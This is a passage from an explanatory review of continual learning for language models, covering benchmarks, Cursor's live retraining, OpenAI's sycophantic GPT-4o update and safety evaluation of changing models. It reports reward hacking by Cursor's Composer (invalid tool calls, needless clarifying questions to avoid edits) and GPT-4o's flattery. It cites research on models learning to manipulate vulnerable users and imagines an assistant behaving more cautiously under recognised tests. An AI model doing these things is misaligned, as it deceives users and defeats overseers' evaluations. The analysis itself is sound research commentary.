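The second kind of change was in facts. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on 500 changed facts at each of three stages, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the changes best, scoring 0.24 out of 1 at the last stage. GRPO did best among the methods that train the weights, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model on the changed facts. On unchanged facts, GEPA's score fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from about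 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers concluded that SDFT was corrupting knowledge that should not have changed.

An appendix to the same paper undermines that conclusion. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat or reorder an entry. For example, one of the "changed facts" was the twin city of São Paulo, which has several. The researchers removed such cases, used a language model to check the rest and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this cleaner test, which was run only once, SDFT and SDPO no longer lost the unchanged facts. SFT and SDFT hardly learned the new ones, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model in SDPO's case. The results still suggest that SDFT resists new facts, but they remove most of the evidence that it damages old ones.

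The third kind was slow drift. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on later years but stayed at 50% on past years. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GRPO got worse, probably because a share price is a noisy reward that often reinforces bad reasoning. The prompting methods also did worse on later years, and GEPA's instructions filled up with generic advice on reading financial reports.

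These gains are less impressive than they look. Each year had 50 test reports, and near the end of the sequence only one later year remained. On 50 reports, 62% accuracy means 31 correct, compared with 25 at 50%, and the difference could easily be luck. Cartridges also built each new memory from all the years so far, whereas the prompting methods were given only the current year's data. The stability of Cartridges may therefore come as much from replay as from compression.

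In the fourth kind of change, the system's own actions altered its environment. An agent might have to create a label in Gmail, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. The researchers tested only ACE and SFT on this kind of change. On chains of three steps, ACE's playbook raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%, but the researchers kept no separate chains for testing the playbook. SFT raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 0% to 40.0% on three-step chains and from 0% to 6.7% on ten-step chains. The training examples for SFT came from stronger models, so its gains don't show an agent learning from its own work.

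The paper argues that prompting alone is not enough for most kinds of change, which require "actual learning". Its results support this view best for new subjects. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of change, and training the weights did not always work. In the first three tests, each method that trained the weights made only about 16 updates per stage, and SFT often used a tenth of the others' learning rate because it collapsed at higher rates. More training or a bigger model might change the order of the methods, and the paper warns against reading the results as a ranking.

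### What other benchmarks find

A strong model can score well on a sequence of tasks without learning anything from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience from earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped before every task. They divided the difference by the room for improvement:

Gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

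If a system scores 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six domains, including software engineering, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these oddities needs fewer exploratory queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database's owner renames the tables, and the system has to work out which of its notes are out of date.

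The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the model's input, did surprisingly well:

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
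| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. It beat most of the ones they tested, but Mem0 matched its gain with the same model at the same price. They tested no method that updates weights, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether such methods would do better. Asawa adds that the tasks were of medium length and may have been too short to expose the limits of in-context learning.

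Storing experience doesn't guarantee that a system will use it well. In his talk, Asawa describes an agent that forecast sales too high, overcorrected, and then went back to its first forecast instead of trying something in between. Another agent dismissed relevant notes from an earlier medical study as belonging to a different kind of study.

The advantage of a full history nearly vanished when Philip and colleagues at Meta mixed the tasks. They shuffled the benchmark's six task sequences with 97 customer-service conversations from a bank, making a stream of 398 problems. With one shared history, four recent models achieved on average only 1.5% of the available improvement over having no history. They then had a language model sort the problems into groups, each with its own history, which raised the figure to 22.2%. Letting the language model also choose among five kinds of memory for each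 group raised it to 28.0%, at 65 to 72% lower cost than the shared history.

So an agent that does varied work needs some way to choose which experience to look at. The size of the benefit is less certain. The shared history was limited to 100,000 tokens, while each separate group could hold that many, so some of the benefit may come from the sorted system's larger memory. The team also chose its five kinds of memory while experimenting on the same benchmark. It found that agents in the original software task could look up later fixes in the project's history, and removed this shortcut for its own tests.

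Other benchmarks test what kind of learning has taken place. ImprintBench, from *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, uses news events, changes to programming tools and users' changing preferences. It tests whether a system can replace outdated information, combine a new fact with old knowledge, use a fact that is only indirectly relevant to the question, and identify gaps in its knowledge. The researchers found systematic failures both in systems that retrieve information and in systems that train on it. *AhaBench* (2026) freezes the weights and varies the experience models get before the same test. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, but every model lost much of its gain when the researchers withdrew their hints.

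### The argument for changing the weights

Patel makes the fullest case for weight updates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. He defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from deployment data, so a chatbot that keeps notes doesn't count. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to define continual learning, and the rest is about three premises.

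Patel's first premise is that the most valuable information appears only when people use the model. A developer can't learn from any training environment how a particular company works, what its staff want from the model, or which mistakes the model makes there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who does endless case studies but never takes an internship. He estimates that a developer uses 30 to 50% of its computing to serve users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

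One reply is that, if the developers' bet on checkable tasks pays off, a model will learn whatever a job requires within a single session. Another is that a developer can collect records of real use and train the next release on them. The first premise therefore supports training on real use, but it doesn't show that the weights must change during that use. The weakness of regular retraining is that it is slow. If a manager tells the model once never to email a certain client, the model can't wait a month to comply, but a stored note would handle that instruction immediately.

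The second premise is that the input can't hold everything a model needs to remember. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token of its input in a KV cache. Suppose an employee's work comes to 20,000 tokens a day, or 2.5 million over six months (125 working days). If each token takes up 150 kilobytes, the cache for those six months needs 375 gigabytes. By comparison, the weights of an eight-billion-weight model take up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. The problem is far worse if a model must learn from millions of users, as Patel wants.

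But a system can summarise old work and retrieve details when they matter, instead of keeping everything in its context. The results from Meta suggest that selecting relevant material helps more than keeping one long history. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes agents trained to work on a subtask separately and then keep only a summary, which needs about a tenth of the active context. Patel concedes that engineers keep finding ways to extend the input.

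A larger input is useful only if the model can use what is in it. In the Berkeley study's Gmail tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which could take in a million tokens, completed 7% of the three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which could take in only 128,000, completed 30%. Gemini was also worse on single steps, at 47% against DeepSeek's 70%, so its weaker general ability may explain much of the gap. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a possible cause of such problems, which is that a model trained on short inputs may do worse when it serves long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Training on longer inputs might fix the problem.

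The third premise is that learning in the weights compresses experience and so generalizes better. Patel points out that few people can recall pages of random numbers and that most remember the gist of what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it elsewhere. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas training could form new ones. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* goes further, saying that no amount of context would be enough.

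The best evidence for this premise comes from Hope, a design by Google researchers in which some parts of the network update quickly and others slowly. They put blocks of this kind into a pre-trained Llama model and gave it material on Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost Manchu once it started on Kalamang. With three speeds of updating, it kept nearly all it had learned from studying one language alone. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

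Much of the evidence on facts favours leaving the weights unchanged, since models usually reason more flexibly from facts in their input than from facts learned in fine-tuning. Self-distillation can narrow this gap. So compressing information into the weights can help a model generalize, but it doesn't do so automatically.

The comparison with people doesn't clearly favour Patel either. He says people have no separation between stored weights and temporary activity. Yet Transformer describes the brain as having two systems: the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, takes a middle position. It argues that people have several kinds of memory that work together across all timescales, while a language model has a hard boundary between its input and its weights.

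The essay also argues that researchers have worried too much about forgetting, which affects large pre-trained models less, and that the bigger gap is positive transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have seen far more mathematics but don't reliably get this benefit. One possible answer is to combine methods, so that a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later trains their contents into its weights. The main obstacles may then be cost and engineering, though the essay leaves open the possibility that something more basic is missing.

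Developers can update a model by continuing to train it from its current weights, so Transformer overstates the difficulty when it says they have to retrain the model on everything it already learned plus the new material. But *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which continued training on newer web text, found that the versions that learned more facts also forgot more, in roughly equal measure. This held across different models, learning rates and adapter sizes. The study used one main test of recent knowledge, so the balance may differ on other tests.

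### What would count as a solution

In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Lambert and Mowshowitz think the problem matters less than Patel does. Lambert called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expects that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. Mowshowitz wrote that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

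These people may have different problems in mind. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) calls the problem "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as summarising documents or extracting data. Baseten sells infrastructure for running such specialised models, so it has an interest in this claim, and it gives no measurements. Its reasoning is still sensible. A narrow task supplies thousands of examples, and a developer can test nearly everything the model has to do and retrain it if the data changes.

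An AI employee is much harder, and Baseten gives two reasons. Nobody can list all of an employee's tasks in advance, so no test can cover them all. An employee may also hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. Baseten expects continual learning to get harder as a model's knowledge broadens, because each update can disturb more of that knowledge. It therefore predicts many specialised models instead of one general one. Its argument for this prediction is weaker, because the essay on positive transfer cites evidence that the things a model learns interfere with each other less in larger models.

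In his 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever argued that the problem is deeper, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but wouldn't make some of the model's mistakes. If Sutskever is right, updating the weights of today's models after every conversation might not help much, because the models would learn too little from each correction.

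In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) ask for more than a way to update weights. They want a system that learns from watching (System A) and from acting (System B), with a third part (System M) that decides when to switch between the two. Liu similarly told *Transformer* that a system should gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it is trying to solve. In current methods, people still do both. Asawa suspects that developers are wrong to finish a model before looking for a way to make it adapt. He would train it to be a continual learner from the beginning, although nobody has shown that this works better.

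By these standards, Douglas's forecast had not come true by the autumn of 2026. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents doing office work with people, still described continual learning as a key challenge for the software that runs them. In November, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) was still investigating whether agents that do machine-learning research learn from one project to the next. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and developers may have unpublished methods that work better. If frequent retraining on one narrow product is enough, his forecast looks much better, because at least one company already retrains this way on its users' behaviour.

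## Training on the behaviour of real users

Cursor retrains two of its coding models on what its users do, one roughly every two hours and the other every five. Both improved, according to the company's own figures. But Cursor had favourable conditions, with a narrow task, a huge number of users, and reactions that arrive within an hour, often within seconds. When OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of a general chatbot, the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers are also testing ways to learn from written feedback, though mostly in small experiments. Nearly all of these systems update one shared model, so they don't learn what a particular user has explained.

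### When to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and she accepts it by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what she will do next, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

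One way to do this is with a separate filter. Jain cites a programmer who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot worked this way. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used RL. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

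0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Without a penalty for rejections, training would never favour showing nothing. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

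To keep the data on-policy, Cursor releases each new version to users before making the next update. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if users had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Cursor does not give the accept rates themselves or explain how it compared the two models.

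A company can also improve this kind of product without retraining it on live users. *Building a Snowflake-Native SQL Autocomplete Model* describes how Snowflake, a data company, trained a new autocomplete model for database queries offline, using RL with another language model as the judge. Users accepted 26.35% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 17.80% of the old model's, even though the new model made 20% more suggestions. The products and starting points differ too much to say which method is better, but Cursor's result would be stronger evidence for live retraining if Cursor had compared it with a good offline alternative.

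### From suggestions to a coding agent

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor first trained it in simulated coding environments. In a March 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. Training on real use avoids having to simulate that person.

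Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and training then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if they show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. The reward is still noisy, and the model improves only with large batches.

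Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users, which is called an A/B test. The results were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the first two only slightly. If the 3.13% is a relative drop and users had complained after 10% of replies, they would now complain after about 9.7%. Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures probably resemble the signals that Composer trains on, so they are not an independent check of whether it does better work.

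Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

Broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid call 90% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time. The valid attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less likely. Nothing makes the broken calls less likely, and the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

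The second hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of replies containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Tab also gets 0 for suggesting nothing, but that is often the right choice because the programmer hasn't asked for anything, whereas a Composer user has asked for work to be done.

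Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live training, but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to finish a job, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. That is true, but both hacks happened because the reward did not capture this, and engineers had to find out why.

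### What live training depends on

Nobody has published an experiment that removes Cursor's advantages one at a time, so the importance of each has to be inferred.

Developers need many reactions because each one is noisy. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because a phone call interrupted them. Suppose an update raises the true accept rate from 30% to 30.3%. For that gap to be twice its standard error, a developer would have to show about 187,000 suggestions from each version. If one in ten of Tab's requests led to a suggestion, Cursor would collect both samples in about 13 minutes. A product with 1,000 reactions a day would need about a year.

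RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's method that ran into this problem. The team modified an open-source coding plugin to report an acceptance when the user pressed the Tab key, and a rejection if she did something else or waited more than 10 seconds. They didn't have enough users, so they had a DeepSeek model score each suggestion from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.5 to 6.9, which was higher than the score of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. The team used the same kind of score for the reward and the test, so some of the gain could be over-optimization. The experiment supports the algorithm but doesn't show that the model could have learned from people.

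Fast feedback allows more frequent on-policy updates. With a two-hour cycle, Cursor can make 12 updates a day, but it could make only two a year if the result of each task took six months to arrive. A narrow task also makes the reward easier to define. For example, when a user accepts a code suggestion, that is a fairly good sign that the suggestion was useful. Tests before release can catch an update that makes the model worse, but only if they cover the behaviour that got worse.

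In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel lists jobs without these advantages, such as helping a candidate win an election or having a profitable day of trading. A campaign can't be replayed, and neither can a Tab request, which gets one suggestion and one reaction. Tab can still learn because it receives millions of similar requests, and luck averages out over them. Few elections are similar enough for that, and voters' concerns change from one to the next.

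A model would therefore need to learn much more from each experience, as a junior lawyer does from a few cases. This ability is called sample efficiency. Patel says current models have a millionth of a human's sample efficiency during training, but he gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as meaning that models are far less efficient.

Cursor expects to face a milder version of this problem. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but future agents may work for several hours before returning to the user. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

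### When users reward flattery

ChatGPT had fast feedback, 500 million weekly users and several kinds of tests before release, but people used it for almost everything. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

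OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

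An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 1.0 on the primary reward but only 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight each signal gets:

| Weight on users' ratings | Reply that corrects the user | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
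| 30% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

If two changes each move 30% of the weight away from the primary reward, training still favours the honest reply with either change alone but favours flattery with both.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model largely because the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If users' ratings were part of the cause of the sycophancy, a test based on those ratings was likely to favour the new model.

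OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and revise how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The last change addresses the reward itself, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, so it is harder to use in a fast training cycle.

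*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used RL to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. In a test with 1,000 typical users, only about 20 would encounter the bad behaviour, so average results would hide it. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, so the experiment is better evidence of what the reward encourages than of how often manipulation would happen.

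OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, training and testing each before release rather than updating the model online. The episode is therefore evidence about the reward, not the speed of updating. Faster updates could make such a mistake harder to contain, though. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem. In that time, a five-hour cycle would have produced about 14 more versions, each trained on reactions to a model that was already too flattering.

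### Learning from what users write

Most users never rate an answer, and a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong. One option is to use signals people give unintentionally. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read a model's answers, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Adding these signals to the text raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. The predictions were still wrong more than a third of the time, and many people would object to having their eyes tracked while they use a chatbot.

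A user's next message often contains more information. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and requests only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for only yes or no. The paper's method scores each token of the original answer as SDFT does, but uses the user's complaint in place of an expert's answer.

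Suppose that after "YES" the model gives a comma a 70% probability before it sees the complaint and 2% after. The comma's score is log(0.02/0.70), or −3.56, so training makes it much less likely. "YES" scores about 0 because the complaint barely changes its probability. A single complaint can therefore correct one part of an answer without anyone giving the complaint a numerical score.

Follow-up messages are hard to learn from because people don't write them to train a model. Someone who asks for more detail may have found the first answer too short, or may have become more interested in the subject. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes training on new answers generated to address users' complaints in two public collections of chats, but still calls such feedback "noisy" as a learning signal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from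 training on a fixed dataset of real conversations and users' long-term histories. It leaves to future work the case where a deployed model keeps learning from new conversations.

More specific feedback seems to help. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback on a model's attempts at problems. Critiquing each step led to accuracy 16.11 points higher than a right-or-wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than showing the teacher a correct solution. They suggest that a correct solution pushes the model to change even the steps it got right, because the solution's wording and approach differ from the model's. The critiques came from another model, and few users would write anything so thorough.

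Cursor used a similar idea to train Composer 2.5. One mistaken tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserted a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn only, it then trained the model without the hint towards the probabilities the model gave with the hint. This gives the model precise feedback on a long task, but somebody or something has to find the mistake first.

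### Lessons from experience, without a score

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole training loop without a numerical reward. The method, OEL, has two stages. In the first, the model reads records of its own attempts at a task and writes down general lessons, adding to the list after each record. In the second, the model trains on the lessons by self-distillation, much as in SDFT, except that the teacher's input contains the lessons instead of an expert's answer. The developer then releases the updated model, collects new records and repeats both stages. Training uses only the stored records, so the developer doesn't need access to the users' systems.

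The team at Microsoft Research tested OEL on small Qwen3 models playing two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6 × 6 grid. The models got no rules and had to work them out from messages about whether a move was legal, hit a wall or reached the goal. After the first round, the shares of games they solved were:

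| Game and model | Source of experience | Without experience | Experience in the input | After training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | Lessons from its own games | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | Lessons from a larger model's games | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Lessons from its own games | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
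| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Raw records of its games | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |

Raw records hardly helped, so the lessons had to be written out. Lessons from a larger model also helped less, perhaps because they relied on strategies the smaller model couldn't carry out. The models kept improving in later rounds, and by the third round of Frozen Lake the smallest model's answers were about 30% shorter. Its instruction-following score stayed close to its starting value, whereas training on the teacher's answers lowered it.

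These results support the idea of turning notes into weights, but the test was much easier than real use. The game's messages made it clear whether the player had won, so they worked almost like a reward. If the start and the goal are always in opposite corners, as in the game's original rules, two holes can be placed on a 3 × 3 grid in only 21 ways. Few of the layouts in the 128 test maps could then have been new to the model, yet it still failed on over two thirds of the maps. Each round also used 1,280 or 6,400 training samples, far more than a user would provide while explaining how her company works.

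### Getting more from each attempt

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for continual learning as a service, focuses on sample efficiency. The system runs behind an ordinary chat interface and trains a LoRA adapter while people or programs use the model. It stores each interaction in a replay buffer, a temporary store from which training draws examples at random. Unlike OEL, it uses a reward of 1 or 0, which a program assigns after checking each answer.

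The researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B. This model, the defender, had to follow several rules at once while another model, the attacker, tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and learned from the results, so its attacks changed as the defender improved. The stream had only 100 scenarios, and the defender saw each one once. This rules out GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same problem.

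With so little data, it would be wasteful to use each example for one update and throw it away. But stored examples become more off-policy with every update. The researchers varied how many updates an example could stay in the buffer, and measured how often the final model resisted the attacks:

| Maximum age of an example, in updates | Reward only (REINFORCE++) | Self-distillation with written feedback (SDPO) |
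|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | Training collapsed | 75.2% |

Without any training, the model resisted 27.2% of the time. Reusing examples clearly helped, up to a point that depended on the method. REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method, learned only from whether each answer passed or failed. In SDPO, the student model trained towards the probabilities of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that also received a message stating whether the answer had broken the rules. The researchers think SDPO could use older data because its teacher changed slowly.

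They also tried in-context learning, with the feedback from earlier scenarios in the model's input. This scored 24.1%, slightly worse than no learning at all. The result is weaker evidence for changing the weights than it first appears, because the input held raw feedback records, limited to 20,000 tokens, with the oldest dropped first. Dong and colleagues found that raw records help much less than lessons drawn from them, so in-context learning might have scored higher here if the input had held lessons instead.

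The final scores also include scenarios the model had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, SDPO averaged 61.2% over the course of training and in-context learning averaged 28.3%, so most of the advantage remains. With results averaged over nine runs, a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. However, the researchers call the system a prototype, and this experiment used only one adversarial task. The task also had a program that checked every answer exactly, which a user explaining a refund policy doesn't supply.

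### One model for everyone

How far these systems count as online learning depends on what the learning is for:

| System | What it learns from | Time between updates | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | One model for all users |
| Composer | Edits and users' reactions | About 5 hours | One model for all users |
| GPT-4o in April 2025 | Thumbs ratings, among other signals | Months | One model for all users |
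| OEL | Lessons from games | One round of play and training | One model, in a laboratory |
| CLaaS | Pass or fail, with written feedback | Seconds to minutes | An adapter for one deployment |

Tab and Composer learn from a stream of live data, and each update depends on how people reacted to the last one, so they count as online learning in small batches. Unlike GPT-4o's occasional updates, they show that frequent retraining can work in a real product, but they learn only how programmers in general react.

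Suppose a programmer tells Composer that her team never uses a certain library. Composer can follow this for the rest of the session through in-context learning. But the next update trains on her reaction along with a vast number of others, mostly from people outside her team. If 70% of users like the library and the model can't tell the groups apart, a reward like Tab's favours suggesting it to everyone, because 70% is above the 25% threshold. More data from all users would reinforce this. For the model to keep following her explanation after the session, it would have to be stored in a note or in weights that only her team uses.

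Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits may differ from the average. Each version would learn from the people who use it, but with much less of the data that made Cursor's method work. An organisation whose staff saw 5,000 suggestions a day would need about 75 days to detect the improvement from 30% to 30.3% that Cursor could detect in minutes from Tab's traffic. The organisation could look for larger improvements, or use methods like CLaaS that get more from each example. Somebody would also have to test its version of the model before every release.

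## Testing, serving and protecting a model that keeps changing

A safety test result applies to one set of weights and may no longer hold after further training. A developer can rerun automated tests on one shared model several times a day, but not on a million private versions. Serving private versions is easier than testing them, because small adapters take far less memory than full copies of the model. Learning from users also puts their data into the weights, where it is hard to find and delete, and gives hostile users a way to change the model.

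### Why a test result expires

Fazl Barez describes current official testing in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). An AI safety institute tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then releases the same model. The report stays valid until the next version because users can't change the weights. If the model learns from its users, however, they are soon using a model that nobody has tested.

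Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses, and most turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them than at other times.

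These cases are hypothetical, but the second could easily result from rewarding a model for satisfying users. Suppose 95% of the people who object to a refusal are honest and 5% are not. If the assistant gives in, both groups get what they wanted and reward it, so the harm never lowers the answer's reward. Earlier experiments also found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. This could help with software that depends on the file, but tests of the model's old answers wouldn't cover any different answers it gives after learning.

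Notes stored outside the model raise a milder form of the same problem. Barez distinguishes them from weight updates because a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The difference is smaller for testing because, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, changes to a system's memory, tool rules or workflow can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The paper recommends testing each update in the exact configuration that users will get.

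### How many models there are to test

In a keynote at the CoLLAS conference, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) extends the argument from testing to training. She says developers can't keep repeating RL on human preferences because it costs too much. This claim is too strong as a general rule, since Cursor repeats RL every few hours on a narrow product. But she also asks how many models there will be, how often they will change and by how much. Of these, the number of models matters most for the cost.

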